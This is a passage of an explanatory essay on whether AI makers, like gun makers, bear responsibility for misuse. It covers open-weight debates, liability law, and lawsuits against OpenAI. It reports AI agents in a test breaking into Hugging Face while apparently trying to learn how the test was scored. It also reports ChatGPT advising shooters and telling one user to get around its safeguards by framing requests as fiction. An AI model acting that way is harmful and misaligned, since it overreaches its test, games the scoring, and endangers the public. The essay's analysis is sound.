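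A defender of the causal claim could quote that last point, since these hackers could already do everything the AI did for them. But the NCSC also said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In terms of the invented example, the chance that a single attack succeeds may hardly have changed, but there are more attacks. The agency gave no estimate of the extra damage. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so its November account may already understate what the newest models can do.

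### Where AI differs from a gun

AI resembles a gun in that it can make an attack easier without supplying the motive. Most of its other features are different.

| Feature | Guns | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Most fire bullets that can wound or kill | Most answer questions and do tasks of nearly any kind |
| Cost of copying | Every gun takes materials and work | Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing |
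| Recall after release | Police can seize guns one by one | A provider can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one |
| Monitoring | The maker sees nothing after the sale | The provider can monitor a closed model but not a downloaded copy |
| Removable safeguards | The owner controls locks and safety catches | Users can train refusals out of open-weight models and sometimes trick closed ones |
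| Scale of harm | Dozens of deaths in the worst shootings by one person | Attacks on many organizations at once, and possibly a pandemic |
| Use in defense | An armed person may deter or stop an attacker | Defenders can find and fix software flaws |

AI's purpose counts in its favor, because restricting a general-purpose model burdens harmless users more than restricting a weapon would. Ng's distinction between technologies and applications rests on this point. But models are also easy to copy, which counts against releasing them openly. A gun law can deny guns to some attackers even after factories have sold millions of them, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later law can keep almost no attackers from using that model.

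*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often don't detect this. Licenses don't help much either. Meta's terms forbade military use, but people in China allegedly used its open models for military purposes.

Gomes (2026) makes the substitution argument for AI in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and informal channels, where nobody can watch them. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. He also points out that researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards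 through the provider's own customization service.

This shows that many people would look for substitutes, but not that the substitutes would be as dangerous in an attacker's hands. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write reports is not much like a terrorist, and a company that can smuggle chips has resources that most criminals lack.

### Do open models help defenders more?

The table's last row was the point of dispute in July 2026, when NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared with the backing of Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and other companies. The letter granted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to threats. It added that closed models can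 be breached too, and that when many outsiders can examine a model, they find and fix more of its flaws.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop terrorists. He agreed with much of the letter but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release.

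Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Each also seems to have picked the field that suits its case. A software company that finds a flaw can send the repair to every customer, which is a better kind of defense than a gun provides. But the repair works only if people install it, and the NCSC's warning was mostly about organizations that neglect the basics. Nobody can send out a repair for the human immune system in the same way. The signatories also don't show that defenders need *open* models, because a provider could give hospitals and security firms early access to a closed one. Their better argument for openness is that defenders who rely on closed models would depend on a few companies, which could refuse them or fail.

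### Waiting for the first disaster

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that people worried about misuse should say so openly but not campaign for a ban. He expects a ban anyway once hackers using open models have done billions of dollars of damage, so he would rather save political goodwill for the risk of AI takeover, which may come without warning.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small AI-assisted attack will frighten governments into a ban. He concedes that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small one happens in between. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but people would still have the models they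 had already downloaded.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open release of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is relative to a world where only closed models have this ability and their safeguards work well. Most of the figure comes from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes a chance of about 0.33% or a worse pandemic.

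The estimate is compatible with Alexander's median of zero, because nearly every year could pass without a death and one terrible year would still make the average enormous. The most doubtful input is the number of competent people who want to cause a pandemic, and one commenter objected that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive plan available to them. The post's estimate also depends on a level of ability that the mid-2025 laboratory trial did not clearly show.

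Despite the deaths, the post does not recommend campaigning against release. It argues that open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of AI, and that this probably reduces the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the harm. Another commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models.

### When no person chooses the harm

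These arguments all concern people who want to do damage. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

On that account nobody had picked Hugging Face as a victim, so the break-in was not misuse in the sense of a person deliberately using a tool to cause harm. The causal claim does not apply to such a case, because there was no determined person who would have found another way without the tool. Human choices still led to the break-in, since OpenAI's staff built the agents and decided to test their hacking skills. California has since sued the company. OpenAI both made and used the agents, so even someone who blames only the user of a tool would have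 to consider whether the developer was to blame.

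## Who is legally responsible when someone misuses a gun or an AI system?

American law generally doesn't follow the responsibility claim, which is that only the person who misuses a tool is responsible for the harm. If a landlord ignores a broken front door for months and an intruder attacks a tenant, the intruder may go to prison and the landlord may still owe the tenant money. Congress passed a law that makes the claim mostly true for gun makers. No such law covers AI companies, and courts are only starting to hear the cases against them.

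### Three routes to a maker

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. The driver of a getaway car is liable because he knows about the robbery and wants it to succeed, but the gas station that filled his tank is not.

A person can be negligent without intending harm. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a gun-control group's guide for lawyers who sue gun companies, describes a mother who phoned a gun shop in 2012 and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. Nobody at the shop wanted a death, but the shop ignored her plain warning and sold the daughter a gun, which she used to kill her father. The mother sued and won in the Missouri Supreme Court.

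A claim of defective design is about the product itself. In many states the injured person must show that the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost.

Foreseeable misuse matters in negligence and design cases because both depend on which dangers the maker should have prepared for. A lighter company can predict that some toddlers will play with its lighters, even though it doesn't want them to, so a jury may ask why it left out a cheap child lock. Plaintiffs have a harder time when the misuse is a deliberate crime, because judges often treat the crime as breaking the link between the company's carelessness and the injury. Judges are less likely to do so when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the company's conduct careless, as with the landlord's door.

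### What Congress did for gun makers

Congress passed PLCAA in 2005 in response to a spate of suits that tried to make gun companies pay for harm done by criminals with their guns. The Act bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over a third party's criminal or unlawful misuse of a firearm. It has six exceptions, and these three matter most here:

- A suit can go ahead if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and this was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a close enough cause for the law to count. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
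- A seller can be liable for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone who the seller should know is likely to misuse it.
- A maker can be liable for a defect in design or manufacture. But if somebody committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the Act treats that crime as the *sole* proximate cause of the injury.

The last of these nearly writes "people kill people" into federal law, but it doesn't protect everyone in the gun trade. In January 2026, according to Everytown Law, a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication.

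The passage of PLCAA suggests that ordinary law did not clearly protect gun makers. Supporters of the Act reply that it only confirmed existing law and spared companies the expense of defeating one baseless suit after another. Congress declared in the Act that the suits rested on theories with no foundation in the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case.

The record gives this view some support. *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* (Levin and Lytton, 2023) reports that no judgment holding a gun maker liable for criminal misuse had ever survived appeal. California's highest court had rejected one such suit in 2001, four years before PLCAA. But plaintiffs had won several cases against gun dealers, so suing the industry over criminals' acts was not absurd. Nobody can know how judges would have ruled on suits against makers after 2005 if Congress had not passed PLCAA.

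Levin and Lytton think that most judges misread the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) as simply a favor to the gun industry. In their view, Congress wanted legislatures, not judges, to decide what legal duties gun companies have to the public, so a state can still allow suits by passing a statute. They also point out that PLCAA protects gun companies partly to protect their customers' right to bear arms. An AI company seeking a similar law would need a different justification, unless it could argue persuasively that the Second Amendment covers software.

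### Mexico's suit and the meaning of helping

In 2021 Mexico tried to use the predicate exception to hold seven American gun makers secondarily liable, suing them for aiding and abetting illegal sales. Mexico has a single gun store, and its government says as many as 90 percent of the guns police recover at crime scenes there came from the United States. It claimed that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to police those dealers, and designed guns to appeal to the cartels. Colt, for example, made a pistol called "El Jefe" and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

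A federal appeals court let Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers proceed. According to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, the judges imagined a maker, a distributor and a dealer standing side by side at the border. In their example, the maker passes ten guns down the line to customers who include eight well-known cartel agents, then keeps supplying more. The judges thought Mexico had alleged something fairly similar.

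In June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, accepts that some illegal sales take place and that the gun makers know it. But to be liable for aiding a crime, a company must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about," a standard quoted from an older case. Mexico had named no particular dealer or sale, and the makers sell to wholesalers, not to dealers. Kagan described the makers as indifferent and called their failure to police the dealers "passive nonfeasance." She added that the pistols Mexico cited might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

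PLCAA barred Mexico's basic complaint that the gun makers had failed to take reasonable care, so Mexico had to prove something much harder. The Court therefore did not find that the gun makers had been careful. AI companies have no equivalent of PLCAA, and they cannot cite the decision to show that they owe the public no care. Their records may also be more damaging than the gun makers' were. Mexico could not identify a specific sale to support its case, but the provider of a closed model may hold the conversation in which a future killer asked for advice.

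### Cox and copyright

In March 2026 the Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were pirating songs. The Court held that knowing some customers infringe is not enough to make a company liable. It limited contributory liability, copyright's version of secondary liability, to companies that induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it.

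Lawyers apply *Cox* to AI because a chatbot, like an internet connection, has many lawful uses and a provider that knows some customers will abuse it. An AI provider that neither encourages piracy nor builds its model for piracy can argue that it isn't liable for what users do. But *Cox* concerns copyright and liability for somebody else's wrong, so it doesn't settle claims about injuries. A family suing over a shooting can argue that the AI company was itself careless, and state negligence law doesn't require them to prove inducement. Also, Cox, the internet provider in the case, only carried its customers' data, whereas a chatbot composes its answers.

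### Florida State University

Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed in the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, has sued OpenAI and the accused gunman. She alleges that ChatGPT told the accused gunman how to operate a gun, when the cafeteria was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract national attention (The Decoder, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*). Florida authorities had also said that ChatGPT told him an attack gets more coverage if children are involved (Jeff Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

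In court, OpenAI has made arguments beyond its public reply that the information was freely available. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal judge to dismiss three of the Florida suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

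If ChatGPT isn't a product, the claim of defective design fails, but a negligence claim could survive. If nobody could have foreseen the attack, the negligence claim would probably fail too. Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on what the gunman typed, and on whether he asked his questions close enough together for a careful company to notice a pattern. The argument about public information partly repeats the causal claim. It is stronger for instructions on operating a gun, which any owner might need, than for advice on how many people to shoot.

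### Tumbler Ridge

Foreseeability is a bigger problem for OpenAI in the Canadian case. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that, according to the victims' lawyers, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account about eight months before the shooting for "gun violence activity and attack planning." The lawyers allege that a safety team recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled the team and closed the account, and she opened another one.

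OpenAI admits that it banned the account and didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for that. It disputes some of the other allegations, including that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, made the decision. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, contrasted the case with somebody "typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'"

By September 2026, the victims and families had brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

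Even so, the plaintiffs have two hard things to prove. American law usually doesn't require anyone to warn strangers about another person's plans. California's highest court made an exception for psychotherapists in 1976, and the plaintiffs need a similar one for a company whose software talks with users. They also have to show that calling the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. Their design claim partly avoids the second problem because it concerns what ChatGPT went on saying to the shooter. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made, and had told her she could get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional.

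No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for either shooting. In September, OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If it wins that motion, Canadian judges may decide the question.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The order does not assign blame. But according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue. That suggests the cases will depend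 partly on those responses, and not only on the fact that OpenAI didn't call the police.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

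The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. American cities had sued gun companies for public nuisance before PLCAA. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

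OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Unlike in the shooting cases, OpenAI has no killer to blame in this one.

Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI in June, accusing it of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. A federal judge has since sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

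### A shield for AI companies?

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given AI developers some of the protection that gun makers have. A developer would not have been liable if its model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan requirement.

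PLCAA's protection applies to criminal misuse of any scale, with exceptions for careless sellers and companies that break gun laws. SB 3444 applied only to catastrophes, including ones involving biological or nuclear weapons, where it would have excused ordinary carelessness. Neither the Florida nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting reached the bill's threshold, so the suits over both could have gone ahead. A developer could therefore have been liable if its carelessness contributed to a shooting that killed eight people, but protected if the same carelessness contributed to thousands of deaths.

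The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that for very dangerous activities, the law typically ignores the company's state of mind. The bill instead made liability depend on it, and Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card." A defender of the bill could say that one disaster of the kind it covers might bankrupt any company, and that fear of this could keep useful models off the market.

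OpenAI testified for SB 3444 and, in April 2026, told reporters that it supported the bill's approach. Experts told Munis that month that the bill was unlikely to pass. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor," which was the bill's main provision, and explained that its silence on that provision had misled people. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the news site Transformer, which described this as apparent backtracking. OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether large developers follow their own safety plans.

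The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would instead classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. In cases under the Act, OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT isn't a product. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect caused their injury, so developers wouldn't be liable for every crime that involves a chatbot.

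### One attack, three suppliers

Suppose a man plans to shoot his former colleagues at a warehouse. He buys a rifle, and over several weeks he asks an AI model how to clear a jam, when the building is fullest and how many deaths would make the national news. He also tells it which colleagues he hates. Then he carries out the attack.

The rifle's maker sold it to a wholesaler a year before the attack and has never heard of the shooter. The maker didn't want the attack to happen, so under *Smith & Wesson* it isn't an accomplice. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) bars the negligence claim against it, and the exception for defects doesn't apply because the shooter committed a crime by firing the rifle. The shop that sold him the rifle could be liable for negligent entrustment if he ranted about his colleagues while buying it.

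If he used a closed model, the provider probably isn't an accomplice either, since it didn't intend for anyone to be shot. Its serious risk is a negligence claim, because every message reached its computers and it could have refused to answer, closed his account or called the police. The families would still have to show that one of these steps would have stopped him. A legal duty to report might also lead providers afraid of lawsuits to send the police the private conversations of many people who would never hurt anyone.

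Now suppose he ran an open-weight model on his own laptop, and a stranger had removed the refusals from that copy. The developer could not have seen or stopped what he did, so a court could examine only the developer's conduct before release, such as whether it tested the model for this kind of use and knew how easily people could remove the refusals. The developer would blame the stranger and argue that the model's marginal risk was small because the man could have found the same advice elsewhere.

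Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source web software Drupal, has proposed that responsibility follows control. This principle fits most of this case. The closed provider had the most control while the man was planning, and it faces the strongest claim. The gun maker and the open-weight developer had no control by then.

But the open-weight developer had complete control until it chose to publish the weights. A zoo that opens a tiger's cage is still responsible for what the tiger does, even though it no longer controls the animal. The principle therefore works better if it covers control at the moment of release as well as afterward. Everyone who sells a car or publishes a chemistry textbook also gives up control, so whether a release is careless depends on how much harm the developer could have foreseen at the time and how much good it could reasonably have expected.

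Counting only later control would also give developers an incentive not to look for misuse. OpenAI is in difficulty over Tumbler Ridge partly because its software flagged the account and its staff discussed it. A company that had never looked would have no such records for a plaintiff to find. Mexico accused the gun makers of taking a similar "see-no-evil" approach to their dealers, and their distance from those dealers helped them win under the law of aiding and abetting. Negligence law can avoid this result because a court can hold a company responsible for what it should have known. Under that standard, a closed provider gains little by switching off its monitoring, and an open-weight developer has a reason to test its model before anyone downloads it.
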